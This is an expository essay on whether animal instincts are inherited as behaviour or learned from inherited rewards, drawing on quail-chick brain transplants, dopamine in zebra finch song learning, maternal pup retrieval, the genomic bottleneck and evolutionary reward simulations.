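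Deprivation experiments can also make experience seem more important than it is. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes seriously disturbed the development of its visual cortex, but closing both left the cortex surprisingly close to normal. Barabási and colleagues attribute this to competition, with inputs from the open eye taking over space that the closed eye would otherwise have held. An animal may therefore perform badly after deprivation because the experimenter created an imbalance.

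### Quail brain tissue in chickens

These experiments all take something away from the animal, but Evan Balaban and his colleagues gave chickens part of a quail's brain. They built on Nicole Le Douarin's technique for tracing what embryonic cells become. *The mechanisms underlying sexual differentiation of behavior and physiology* describes how, after about a day and a half of incubation, a surgeon cuts out tissue that would have formed part of the chick's brain and replaces it with the matching tissue from a quail embryo. At that age, the tissue has no working circuits and has received no signals from eyes or ears. If the chick later behaves like a quail, that behaviour cannot come from anything the donor learned.

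Balaban, Marie-Aimée Teillet and Le Douarin reported in 1988 that some chicks with quail tissue in their brains crowed in a pattern resembling a quail's. The chicks still had a chicken's throat and vocal organ, so the change was in how their brains controlled them. Chickens and quail also move their heads differently when they crow. In 1997 Balaban showed that quail tissue in one part of the brain altered the sound, while quail tissue in another part altered the head movements. In a normal bird the two are so well coordinated that crowing looks like a single inherited act, but evolution seems to have changed each of them separately.

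Hybrids between two species of quail support the idea that birds inherit patterns of crowing. *Interspecific Hybridization as a Tool to Understand Vocal Divergence* compares 163 birds and reports that Japanese quail usually crowed once in a bout and never more than twice, while European quail crowed three to eight times. Hybrids were in between. Unlike the transplants, a comparison of hybrids does not indicate where in the brain the difference lies.

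Soon after hatching, chicks, ducklings and several other young birds prefer to approach the calls of their own species. *When sounds come alive* reports another set of transplants, in which chicks that had received neural tissue from quail embryos came to prefer quail calls.

The transplants show that embryonic brain tissue can carry a species' way of acting and its way of choosing among sounds. The crowing results favour an inherited policy, since it is hard to imagine what would reward a chick with a chicken's body for crowing like a quail. The results on calls come closer to supporting the reward view. If the chick finds the sound of a quail rewarding, the transplant has moved part of a reward function from one species to another.

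However, a chick might approach a sound without finding it rewarding. As with rats' aversion to fox urine, experimenters would have to test whether the chick will learn an unrelated act, such as pecking a disc at the other side of the pen, to turn on a recording of a quail. Zador mentions that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see them. This is good evidence for an inborn preference, but experimenters would still have to test whether the monkeys would work to see a face.

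Like Gottlieb's ducklings, a chick with transplanted quail tissue in its brain might owe its preference to sounds it made itself before hatching. The preference would still be an instinct, but the transplanted tissue might not contain it. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the embryos still sounded like chickens, or prevent them from calling.

Grafts can also change behaviour through their effects on the rest of the body. *The mechanisms underlying sexual differentiation of behavior and physiology* describes an experiment by Manfred Gahr, who exchanged forebrain tissue between male and female quail embryos. Genetic males given female forebrain tissue did not mount females as adults and crowed only in a rudimentary way. These birds also had little testosterone, which male quail need in order to mate, so the low hormone level could explain the result even if the female tissue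 had the circuits for male behaviour. A hormone shortage is a less likely explanation for the chickens that crowed like quail, because it would probably weaken the crow without giving it another species' pattern.

### What share of behaviour is innate?

Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Barabási and colleagues more cautiously propose that a large fraction of adaptive movement sequences and reflexes may be innate. None of the experiments described here can establish what share of behaviour is innate, and more experiments of the same kind could not either.

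The sample is small and far from random. It consists of red squirrels, swallows, pigeons, house mice, two species of *Peromyscus*, zebrafish less than a week old, and chickens with transplanted quail tissue. The *Peromyscus* came from laboratory stocks founded in 1948 and 1952. Most of the animals were young, and the behaviours were burying, flying, washing, digging, following stripes, crowing and approaching a call. Researchers chose these behaviours partly because they are stereotyped and easy to measure. They are unlikely to rear a squirrel in isolation to test behaviour that clearly depends on local knowledge, such as finding its way to a particular oak.

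Behavioural differences can also look inborn without being inherited. Wild deer mice on islands and on the mainland differ in aggression, but when researchers raised the offspring of wild mice in the same laboratory, the difference showed no inherited component (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022, *Behavioral genetics and genomics*). Watching adults is therefore not enough to establish that a behaviour is instinctive.

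Counting innate behaviours also requires a unit. An observer might count nut burying as one behaviour, and record it as innate if the squirrel inherits both the movements and when to make them. Another observer might count six behaviours: carrying the nut, digging, pushing, covering, choosing a site and finding the nut again. If the squirrel learned the last two, the innate share would fall to two-thirds, although the squirrel would be doing the same thing. Measuring by time instead would give another answer. An hour of a honey bee's foraging might combine an inherited readiness to search for nectar with a learned route to a patch of clover, and there is no obvious way to divide the hour between them.

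Geneticists do publish percentages, but these measure how much of the variation among animals is genetic, not how much of a behaviour is innate. Hoekstra and Robinson estimate that genetics can explain about 24% of the variation in burrowing among oldfield mice, based on how consistently individual mice dig. If every oldfield mouse inherited an identical plan, genes would explain none of the differences between their burrows, even if no mouse had to learn anything. Conversely, if squirrels differed genetically in how much they liked acorns, they might learn different routes through the same wood. The differences between their routes would then be partly genetic, although each squirrel had learned its own.

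Finally, most of these experiments measure an animal's first attempts, whereas the question is usually about adult behaviour. A squirrel's first and hundredth attempts at opening a nut share many of the same movements, but only the later one uses the shell's grain efficiently. To estimate the innate share of adult behaviour in even one species, researchers would have to record what adults do over a whole year, agree on how to divide it into parts, and run deprivation experiments on a random sample of those parts, which no study has done.

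## Instincts that are learned from inherited rewards

An adult male zebra finch sings a phrase of three to seven syllables, lasting about a second, and repeats it with very little change. A young male learns to sing by practising and sings well about three months after hatching, though the adult song looks as inborn as a squirrel's patting.

A song learned in this way is not an instinct by the definition used here. It still matters to the reward view because it is species-typical behaviour that each bird seems to learn by working towards a standard that is at least partly inborn. If many apparent instincts develop like this, inherited rewards explain more than the rearing experiments suggest. How much they explain also depends on whether the reward creates a behaviour out of something quite unlike it, refines a movement the animal already makes, or only controls when the animal makes it.

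### From babbling to song

Only male zebra finches sing. A young male first listens to an adult tutor, usually his father, and memorises the song. *Dopamine Dynamics Drive Birdsong Learning* (Qi, 2024) puts this stage at roughly 25 to 60 days after hatching and notes that hearing the song forty times a day can be enough. He also starts singing at about day 40, at first making noisy, disorganised sounds that biologists compare to a baby's babbling. Recognisable syllables then appear, but they vary a lot between attempts. By about day 90, after tens or hundreds of thousands of attempts, he has settled on a close copy of the tutor's song.

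The bird has to hear himself sing as well as memorise the song. In zebra finches the listening and practising stages overlap, but in white-crowned sparrows eight to ten months can separate them. When researchers deafened sparrows during this gap, the birds could not properly develop the song they had memorised. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* describes damage that affects only the earlier stage. Cutting one of the inputs to HVC, a brain region involved in producing song, disrupts learning only if it happens before a bird has learned his tutor's song.

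Young finches improve even when they practise alone in soundproof rooms, where no other bird can respond and singing brings no food. If they are learning from reward, the reward has to come from comparing what they hear with what they remember. A simple reward function of this kind would be

r = −d(s, m)

where s is the sound the bird hears himself make at some moment in the song, m is the sound he remembers his tutor making at that moment, and d measures how different the two sounds are. A perfect match scores 0, and anything else scores less. A finch could inherit this rule, but he would have to get m from his tutor.

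### Dopamine and wrong notes

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made adult finches hear false errors in their own singing. While a bird sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond sound over one chosen syllable in a little under half of his renditions. The sound was either a snippet of his own song in the wrong place or a synthetic noise that resembled parts of it. The researchers recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to other regions, and 17 of them responded to the errors. These neurons fired 75% less, on average, just after a distorted syllable, and 77% more at the same point in undistorted renditions. The researchers traced the connections of 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that birds need for learning song, and 13 of those 14 responded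 to the errors.

A reward prediction error should behave this way, and it should also depend on how often the bird expects a mistake. To test this, the researchers distorted one syllable 49% of the time and another 20% of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should learn to expect 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.80 from the second. A clean rendition then gives an error of +0.49 for the first and +0.20 for the second. The neurons increased their firing by 67% and 22%, roughly in proportion to these errors.

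The formula is less accurate for distorted renditions. It gives errors of −0.51 and −0.80, but firing fell by 59% and 63%, with no detectable difference between the two. When the reward is food, dopamine firing also differs little between rewards that fall slightly short of expectation and those that fall far short. Dopamine neurons fire slowly to begin with, so their firing rate may have little room to drop.

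When the researchers played recordings of the distorted and undistorted song to birds that were not singing, the neurons responded to both in the same way, which suggests that the birds did not simply dislike the noise. A sound was bad only when the bird was singing and should have been making a different one. Sugar, by contrast, tastes sweet to a rat whatever the rat is trying to do. Any reward function for song has to take into account what the bird is doing at that moment and what he remembers.

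The comparison may take place in AIV, a region next to the song system. AIV receives signals from auditory areas and sends signals to the dopamine neurons. In *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014) found that neurons in AIV responded quickly to disruptive sounds during singing but not at other times. Birds with damage to AIV learned their songs poorly.

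Other experiments had shown that dopamine can change an adult finch's song. When researchers activated the dopamine fibres in Area X each time a finch happened to sing a syllable at a high pitch, he began to sing it higher. This does not show that young finches learn their songs the same way, because the experimenters chose which notes to reinforce.

### Young finches practising alone

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine in Area X while young finches practised naturally, without distorting what the birds heard. Six males grew up with their parents until they were about 47 days old, by which time finches have usually memorised the tutor's song. The researchers then isolated the birds and recorded them between days 61 and 100. For 25 syllables, they measured how close each rendition was to the bird's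 adult version, compared with his previous 11 renditions. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions in 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth in all 25.

The bird's renditions of a syllable later the same day also tended to move towards the variants that had been followed by more dopamine.

The signal depended on both the quality of the latest attempt and recent performance. Suppose a finch's recent attempts at a syllable average 60 out of 100. An attempt worth 70 then gives an error of +10. A few weeks later, when his average is 80, the same attempt gives −10. A signal that measured only the distance from the goal would be the same for both attempts. Comparing each attempt with a moving average lets a bird learn from small improvements while his song is still poor, and keeps him from settling for that quality later.

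According to the journal's *Author Correction*, an error in converting sound files affected 15.9% of the audio data, but the researchers repeated their analyses with the original recordings and reached the same conclusions.

The main result suggests that dopamine reinforces song, but it does not show that resemblance to the tutor triggers the dopamine, because quality was measured by closeness to the bird's own adult song. If dopamine reinforced sounds that had nothing to do with the tutor, the bird would drift towards those sounds, they would become his adult song, and renditions closer to it would still have had more dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues have some separate evidence that resemblance does trigger it. When a bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to his own, renditions that contained the element came with more dopamine than renditions that lacked it.

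Qi, Schreiner and colleagues (2025), in *Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning*, measured progress differently. They trained a neural network to estimate a bird's age from the sound of a syllable. For a 70-day-old finch, the estimate might be 73 days for one rendition and 68 for the next. They also found that dopamine was higher after renditions that were advanced for the bird's age.

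For her dissertation, Qi blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the song region of seven juveniles for a day. A syllable normally comes to sound about a day older each day, but with the receptor blocked, the syllables matured much less, even though the birds did not practise significantly less. The drug also did not noticeably alter the pitch, loudness or length of their syllables.

In the Simons Foundation's *Singing Finches Tell Us How Dopamine Levels Guide Adolescent Learning* (2025), Gadagkar calls his group's study the first demonstration that dopamine mediates the learning of natural behaviour during development. The study's own conclusion is more cautious, and rightly so. Blocking dopamine all day shows that learning needs dopamine, but dopamine may only have to be present. To show that its brief rises and falls drive the learning, researchers would have to alter them after particular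 renditions in young birds and see whether the song changed accordingly. This has worked in adults, so it would be surprising if it failed in juveniles.

In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) have since traced some of the learning to a particular set of connections in the basal ganglia. When they briefly switched these connections off, young finches went back to singing a less mature version of their song. Artificially increasing activity there made the birds learn faster for a while, but according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*, they could end up with worse copies of the tutor's song. Faster learning helps a finch only if something keeps directing it towards the right song.

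Dopamine reflects more than prediction errors. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) reports that dopamine rose whenever a young bird practised, even if he sang badly. This might help solve Byrnes's puzzle of why a poor singer keeps practising, though Qi's birds sang nearly as much as usual with their dopamine receptors blocked. *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong* reports that when adults sing to females, dopamine dips before each phrase and peaks near its start. Learning also depends on acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, which does not track how well the bird has sung.

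Dopamine may also affect song in ways that don't involve reward learning. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* reports that losing dopamine disrupted the adjustments Bengalese finches normally make to their singing when experimenters alter the pitch they hear. In principle, the finches don't need a reward to make these adjustments. A bird that hears himself singing too high can correct this by singing lower, whereas if he had only a low reward to go on, he would have to try something else to find out which way to change his pitch.

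### The inherited part of the standard

A zebra finch raised by Bengalese finches copies the sounds of their song, so he does not inherit his father's particular song. But Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) found that fostered birds sing these sounds in the rhythm of their own species, with silent gaps of the length typical of zebra finches. They also found neurons in the auditory cortex that respond to the gaps and that, during the learning period, fired selectively to zebra finch song. Zebra finch timing may sound right to the bird from the start, which would make it part of an inherited standard. Or the bird may inherit a tendency to sing at that pace, which would be part of a policy. The neurons make the first explanation more plausible, because they respond to what the bird hears.

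Sparrows provide better evidence that birds inherit part of the standard. In *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn*, Marler (1999) compares song sparrows and swamp sparrows that grew up without hearing adult song. Both species sang abnormally, with longer notes and pauses and about half the usual number of song types, but they were still easy to tell apart. A wild song sparrow has ten or twelve song types, about three times as many as a wild swamp sparrow, and the ratio was about the same in the isolated birds. On all twelve features that Marler lists, the isolated birds of the two species differed in the same direction as wild ones.

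These differences could come from inherited ways of moving the vocal organ. But sparrows that cannot hear themselves sing much less structured songs than isolated sparrows that can. An isolated bird has no tutor's song to match, so he must be using his hearing for something else. The natural explanation is that he inherits a rough idea of how his species should sound and adjusts his singing towards it. He might only be using his hearing to keep his own song steady, but this would not so easily explain why it has several parts, like a wild song sparrow's.

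The tutor's song then supplies the detail. It is still uncertain how a memory of that song becomes a standard, but Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose a fairly simple mechanism in *Correctness is its own reward*. In their computer model, a circuit of auditory neurons is exposed to the tutor's song many times and learns to cancel it out. Afterwards, the neurons stay fairly quiet when the bird sings correctly and become active when he makes a mistake. The same circuit therefore stores the song and detects departures from it. Gong and colleagues used the circuit's signal to train a simple reinforcement learning program, which learned to reproduce recordings of adult song.

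On this account, the finch inherits an incomplete reward function, and listening completes it. He memorises the tutor's song just by hearing it, without reward, but reward plays a large part once he starts to practise. His first sounds are nothing like the adult song, so reward seems to create the behaviour from an inherited urge to sing and readiness to try varied sounds.

The eastern phoebe, a North American flycatcher in the same order of birds, sings both of its species' song types normally even when it grows up in isolation. Marler cites an experiment by Donald Kroodsma and Masakazu Konishi in which phoebes developed normal song even though they could not hear themselves, so the sound of their own song could not have rewarded them.

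### Gathering pups

A female mouse that finds a pup outside the nest carries it back in her mouth. Mice all over the world do this in much the same way, but the behaviour seems to be at least partly learned. Females that are new to pups often retrieve them badly or not at all, and improve over several days of living with them.

In *A dopaminergic reward prediction error signal shapes maternal behavior in mice* (2023), Xie, Huang and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons as mice got better at retrieving pups. How well a mouse retrieved pups depended on how active these neurons had been on earlier trials, but their activity on a given trial did not seem to drive her behavior on it. This is what one would expect if the signal drives learning. When the researchers changed whether a mouse expected to reach a pup, the neurons responded as they would if contact with a pup were a reward. Switching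 the neurons off at the moment of contact greatly slowed the development of retrieval.

The proposed reward is contact with the pup, and there is independent evidence for this in rats. In 1969 Warren Wilsoncroft reported that mother rats would repeatedly press a bar when each press delivered a pup, which they then carried to the nest. Bar pressing is not an inherited part of how rats care for their young, so the pups must have been rewarding.

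Even so, reward seems to contribute less here than it does for the finch. Xie and colleagues describe it as refining retrieval step by step. Nothing in their results suggests that a mouse begins with random movements and learns by trial and error to lift a pup in her jaws. She may inherit the grip and the tendency to carry, and learn from contact with pups to go to them quickly and bring them back every time. Researchers would need detailed films of the first retrievals, like those of digging mice, to find out whether reward also creates the movements.

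### Working for the sight of a parent

In imprinting, ducklings and chicks follow a conspicuous moving object soon after hatching and come to prefer whatever they have followed. Under natural conditions, the object is their mother. As with chicks that approach quail calls, following does not by itself show that a bird finds the object rewarding, so experimenters have tested whether the bird will learn an unrelated act to bring the object into view.

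Neil Peterson reported in 1960 that ducklings learned to peck a disc when pecking gave them a view of the moving object they had imprinted on. In *The reinforcing properties of conspicuous stimuli in the imprinting situation* (1969), Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese tested chicks and ducklings that had not yet imprinted. These birds learned to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light. The light had never come with food, warmth or a mother, so it could not have been a conditioned reinforcer and must have been rewarding from the start.

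This is some of the clearest evidence in any species for an inherited reward that an animal can use to learn a new act. But the experiments do not show that chicks learn to follow their mothers in the same way. A chick approaches and follows before it has had much chance to learn that following keeps an object in sight. The reward may keep the chick following, and may teach it to get around an obstacle between it and its mother, but the chick does not need the reward to learn to walk after her.

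A chick also doesn't have to be rewarded for learning what its mother looks like, since chicks can imprint on something they have only watched. As with a young finch listening to his tutor, exposure changes what the chick will later find rewarding. An inherited reward function can begin with a liking for conspicuous moving things, without containing a picture of a hen. That is usually good enough if the first such thing a chick sees is its mother.

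### Better aim and fewer false alarms

Animals can also improve or suppress an instinct without any obvious reward. Laughing gull chicks peck at a parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Jack Hailman reported in *How an Instinct Is Learned* (1969) that newly hatched chicks hit a painted model of the bill with about a third of their pecks, and that share rose to about three-quarters within a few days in the nest.

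Some of this improvement may be maturation, as chicks become steadier on their feet, but Hailman attributed part of it to practice. Food could be the reward, since an accurate peck is more likely to produce a meal. However, a chick that stands too far away tends to fall forward when it pecks, and one that stands too close pushes itself back. The chick can learn from these errors which way to adjust, as a finch does when he hears himself singing too high, without having to try various distances and remember which ones led to food.

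Chicks also become choosier. At first they peck about as readily at a model of a herring gull's head as at a model of their own species' head, but after about a week in the nest they prefer their own. They may have learned to associate a dark head and a red bill with food, or they may just have become familiar with their parents, as an imprinted duckling does. Either way, the chick pecked before it learned anything from its parents, and experience refined its aim and narrowed its choice of target.

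Experience can also determine whether an animal uses an instinct. Mice run for shelter when a dark shape expands overhead. Mederos and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, found that mice learned to stop running after repeated exposure to a shadow that never harmed them. The mice needed certain visual areas of the cortex while they were learning but not afterward, because the change was then in a deeper structure, the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, which can suppress escape.

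A reward theorist could say that each harmless shadow turned out better than the mouse expected, or that running away wasted its time. Both are possible, but the experiment does not require either explanation, since many animals stop responding to a stimulus simply because it is repeated. Mederos and colleagues found that endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, weakened the inhibition of cells in that structure, which let those cells restrain escape more strongly. The mice learned when not to run, without having to learn or unlearn running itself.

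Reward can govern the use of a movement in this way. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* (2023) describes mice wandering about an open space with no food and no task. Dopamine in part of their basal ganglia rose and fell as they went from one brief movement to the next. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* reports that when the experimenters stimulated dopamine fibres each time a mouse made a particular movement it already had, the mouse made that movement more often, and kept doing so after the stimulation stopped.

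## Whether evolution could write a reward function

The experimenters who stimulated dopamine fibres in wandering mice chose which movement to reward. In ordinary life, the mouse's own brain has to choose. The mouse may have learned some of its standards for choosing, but learning improves behaviour only if something sorts good changes from bad ones, so it needed an earlier standard to learn those. If it learned the earlier standard too, it needed another before that. Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one standard must be unlearned, since otherwise the regress would never end. A rat can come to like a click because food follows it, and then a light because the click follows it, but the series has to start with something the rat liked without any such history, such as the taste of food.

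The argument is sound, but its conclusion is limited. The unlearned standard does not have to be a reward. When an animal learns the layout of a wood by correcting its predictions, the standard is accuracy. The standard also does not have to be complete at birth, since a young zebra finch gets part of his from a tutor. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* describes simulated creatures that change their own reward functions as they learn, and that gave up a harmful behaviour they had at first found rewarding. By Batali and Grundy's argument, whatever guides such changes must include something the creatures did not learn.

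The psychologist Clark Hull thought that very little of what animals find rewarding is unlearned. In his theory, animals have a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Anything that reduces a drive is rewarding, and everything else an animal likes has become rewarding by association. A genome would need little space to encode those drives. But Singh and colleagues list a good deal of evidence against Hull's theory. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. Animals that are not hungry still prefer some foods to others, and they have taste preferences from early infancy. Harry Harlow's monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Animals seem to inherit a longer list of rewards than Hull's, which raises the question of how much a genome can hold.

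### Room in the genome

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 100 million base pairs of DNA. Each base pair can store 2 bits, so the genome can hold about 200 million bits. A table of which neurons connect to which would need one bit for each of its 302 × 302 = 91,204 entries, or about 1/2,000 of that capacity. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* to show that a worm could inherit its wiring connection by connection.

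The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. The cortex has about 10 billion neurons, so identifying one of them takes about 33 bits. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, so a full list of connections would take roughly 10¹⁵ bits, which is five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of Shuvaev's co-authors, says the cortex could store 32 years of high-definition video and the genome about an hour.

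Zador, another co-author, calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*. Genes for a large brain must mostly contain rules for making connections. Some rules are very short, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which will wire a grid of any size. Others depend on molecules on cell surfaces, which growing nerve fibres use to find their targets.

The figure for the cortex covers every connection in an adult brain, including those that experience has set. The inborn part might need far fewer bits, so the mismatch does not show that most behaviour must be learned. The number of bits it needs depends on how well a working network can be compressed, which Shuvaev and colleagues tested with artificial networks.

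The researchers gave each artificial neuron a tag made of ones and zeros, a little like a real neuron's surface molecules. A small "genome" network took the tags of any two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. They trained a large network briefly on a task, adjusted the genome network to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the genome network, and repeated the cycle. After 500 rounds, they tested the rebuilt network before training it further.

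| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct for an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either task. The large digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the genome network that rebuilt it to 94% accuracy had 1,973. Shuffling the rebuilt connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the genome network had captured how the connections were arranged, not just the right mix of strong and weak ones.

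The compressed networks started out better, but on the photographs they did not learn any faster afterwards. Networks compressed on digits even learned to classify clothes somewhat more slowly than untrained ones. Compression worked better between photographs and house numbers, where the first layers seem to have learned features useful for both.

For the video game BeamRider, the large network had 3.3 million adjustable numbers and learned from the score. It still played very well from the start after roughly 3,500-fold compression, but Koulakov estimates that the human genome would need 400,000-fold compression to encode the cortex. The method also has an advantage over evolution because each round writes what the large network has learned back into its genome. The experiment therefore shows that short genomes for competent networks exist, but not that mutation and selection would find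 them.

### Compact wiring or compact rewards

The genome networks encoded wiring that played the game, and the researchers supplied the score, so a policy passed through the bottleneck. A reward function would also have to pass through it, as the wiring of the circuits that compute reward. Limited space rules out policies and reward functions that are long lists, and it favours whichever of the two is shorter for a given behaviour. It favours neither in a worm, because the worm's genome has room to spare.

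Another of their experiments bears more directly on instinct. A simulated cheetah was rewarded for moving forward quickly and penalized slightly for using force. Cheetahs that started with random connections sometimes learned to run, but more often they tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, which earned about as much reward. Cheetahs rebuilt from a compressed genome ran conventionally from their first attempt. The same body and simple reward can lead to very different gaits, yet members of a real species usually move similarly. Inherited wiring explains this similarity more easily than a reward for speed does. However, the genome was compressed only about fivefold. The simulated cheetah also had no skin, and a reward function that included pain would soon discourage a real cheetah from tumbling on its head or sliding on its back.

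Shuvaev and colleagues put Zador's argument for early competence into a formula for an animal's chance p of still being alive:

p(t + 1) = p(t)[1 − β(1 − c(t))]

where c is the share of its responses that are correct at time t and β sets how dangerous a mistake is. Let β be 0.1. An animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.994 chance of surviving each step, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 0.91 chance. If neither improves, their chances of surviving ten steps are about 94% and 39%. An animal that inherits only a reward function starts in the second position and has to learn its way out.

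Inherited rewards do better where the right action varies from place to place, as with the burrow on the grid. So the size of an animal's genome cannot tell us how much of its instinctive behaviour comes from rewards. Knowing how many bits a real reward function takes up would help, but nobody knows this. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to find out what rewards a brain uses, such as comparing species or working backwards from behaviour. Working backwards will not be enough alone, because every policy has some reward function that fits it.

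### Evolving goals in a computer

Simulations can at least show whether selection finds useful rewards when rewards can evolve. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a simulation in which agents lived among plants, carnivores, trees and walls. Each agent inherited two networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move, and the evaluation network turned the same input into a number rating the situation. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, so it was an inherited reward function. The action network started with inherited settings and changed through learning.

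The reward at each step was the change in evaluation:

r = E(now) − E(before)

If an agent moved north and its evaluation rose from 0.4 to 0.6, it became more likely to move north in that situation. An agent whose inherited evaluation favoured carnivores would learn to approach them, and would probably leave few descendants.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that lasted to the end of the simulation. They did not publish survival statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each run ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

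| Agents | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning without evolution | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution without learning | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning again lasted longest, but only 6% longer than learning alone. Agents in the learning-only populations inherited nothing from successful parents, so their goals cannot have evolved. Most of the benefit in these runs therefore came from learning with unevolved goals. This weakens the case for citing the simulation as proof that evolved rewards matter, although 2,000 steps is very little time for evolution. Replacing both networks with short lists of if-then rules raised the mean to 1,277, a bigger gain than evolution had produced in the networks.

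The rebuilt networks had 28 inputs each. The evaluation network had one output and the action network had two, so a simple count of connections gives 28 numbers for the first and 56 for the second. In a world this simple, a reward function is not much shorter than a policy.

Ackley and Littman also kept running one successful population far beyond the original time limit. Early on, its inherited goals mattered most, because agents that valued the right things could learn how to get them. Later generations inherited more of the useful actions. This is the *Baldwin effect*, in which selection gradually makes innate what earlier generations had to learn, as may have happened with bees and scented flowers.

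Roy (2026), in *Not so Basic Instinct*, models this change for behaviour that requires several steps to succeed. If an animal has a 0.8 chance of learning each of five steps, it completes the sequence with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Raising the chance for each step to 0.9 increases that probability to 0.59. If four of the steps are already innate, the same improvement raises it only from 0.8 to 0.9. Selection for better learning therefore weakens as more steps become innate. Roy argues that the steps most likely to become innate are those that are hard to learn and useful in many tasks, while the links specific to one task stay flexible. A squirrel that inherits scratching and patting but learns where to bury nuts would fit this pattern.

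Roy assumes that what animals find rewarding broadly agrees with what helps them reproduce so, as with the bees, the rewards would have come first.

Evolution can reduce an animal's dependence on reward in another way. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) observes that learning from reward is slow because a reward signal carries little information. A mutation might let other information affect what the animal learns, and selection would keep the mutation if it helped. After many such changes, the species would still learn the behaviour but need less reward. Gull chicks may learn this way when they correct their distance from the bill after falling forward. In that case, evolution has written part of a learning rule, which is neither a reward function nor a finished policy.

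### Rewards that do not copy fitness

Ackley and Littman made the search for good goals fairly easy because their evaluation network received direct readings of the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether useful goals would evolve from less obvious information. Their agents sensed only a number from 0 to 15, written as four binary digits. In one of their worlds, each action flipped one digit. States with exactly two 1s raised fitness, states with three or four lowered it, and the rest had no effect. An agent at 0111 should therefore flip one of its 1s, but nothing in the input marked that state as bad.

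In some of these worlds, the populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour, while in others learning helped less. The successful evaluations also had systematic errors, and some of these errors made the agents behave better than accurate evaluations would have.

Singh and colleagues' experiment with boxes of food shows how an error can help. One of the candidates in their search simply copied fitness, so the best reward function, r*, could not do worse than that copy. In the version where the boxes held food throughout life, the best copy gave 0.7 for eating and −0.005 for everything else. The best reward function overall had these values:

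| Agent's state | Boxes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten | Both open | 0.7 |
| Just eaten | One open, one closed | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One just opened, the other open | 0.2 |
| Hungry | One just opened, the other closed | 0.1 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 |
| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 |

An open box took ten steps on average to close, and the agent couldn't reach the food inside until the box had closed and the agent had reopened it. Walking to the other box usually took less time than waiting. Agents with the best reward function learned to run back and forth and eat from both boxes, whereas agents whose reward function copied fitness mostly waited beside one. The extra reward for opening boxes had to be about the right size, because some reward functions led agents to keep opening boxes instead of eating.

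These seven numbers don't specify where the boxes are. The same reward function worked in every environment, and each agent learned the route between its own two boxes. An inherited route would have failed whenever the boxes were in other corners.

### Fear of predators but not of pits

More recent simulations leave it to birth and death to select the rewards. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, began with agents that had to keep up their energy to survive and breed. They then added predators in Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*. Each prey animal's reward was

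r = w₁n + 0.01w₂f + 0.1w₃s + 0.1w₄d

where n is the amount of food it has just eaten, f is its effort, s is the closeness of the nearest fellow prey and d is the closeness of the nearest predator. Closeness runs from 0, for out of range, to 1, for touching. A prey animal with w₄ = −20 that sees a predator at closeness 0.5 loses 1 from its reward, even if the predator never harms it.

Offspring inherited the four weights with small random changes. They inherited no behaviour, so every newborn had to learn to move, feed and escape from scratch. The first generation's weights were all close to zero.

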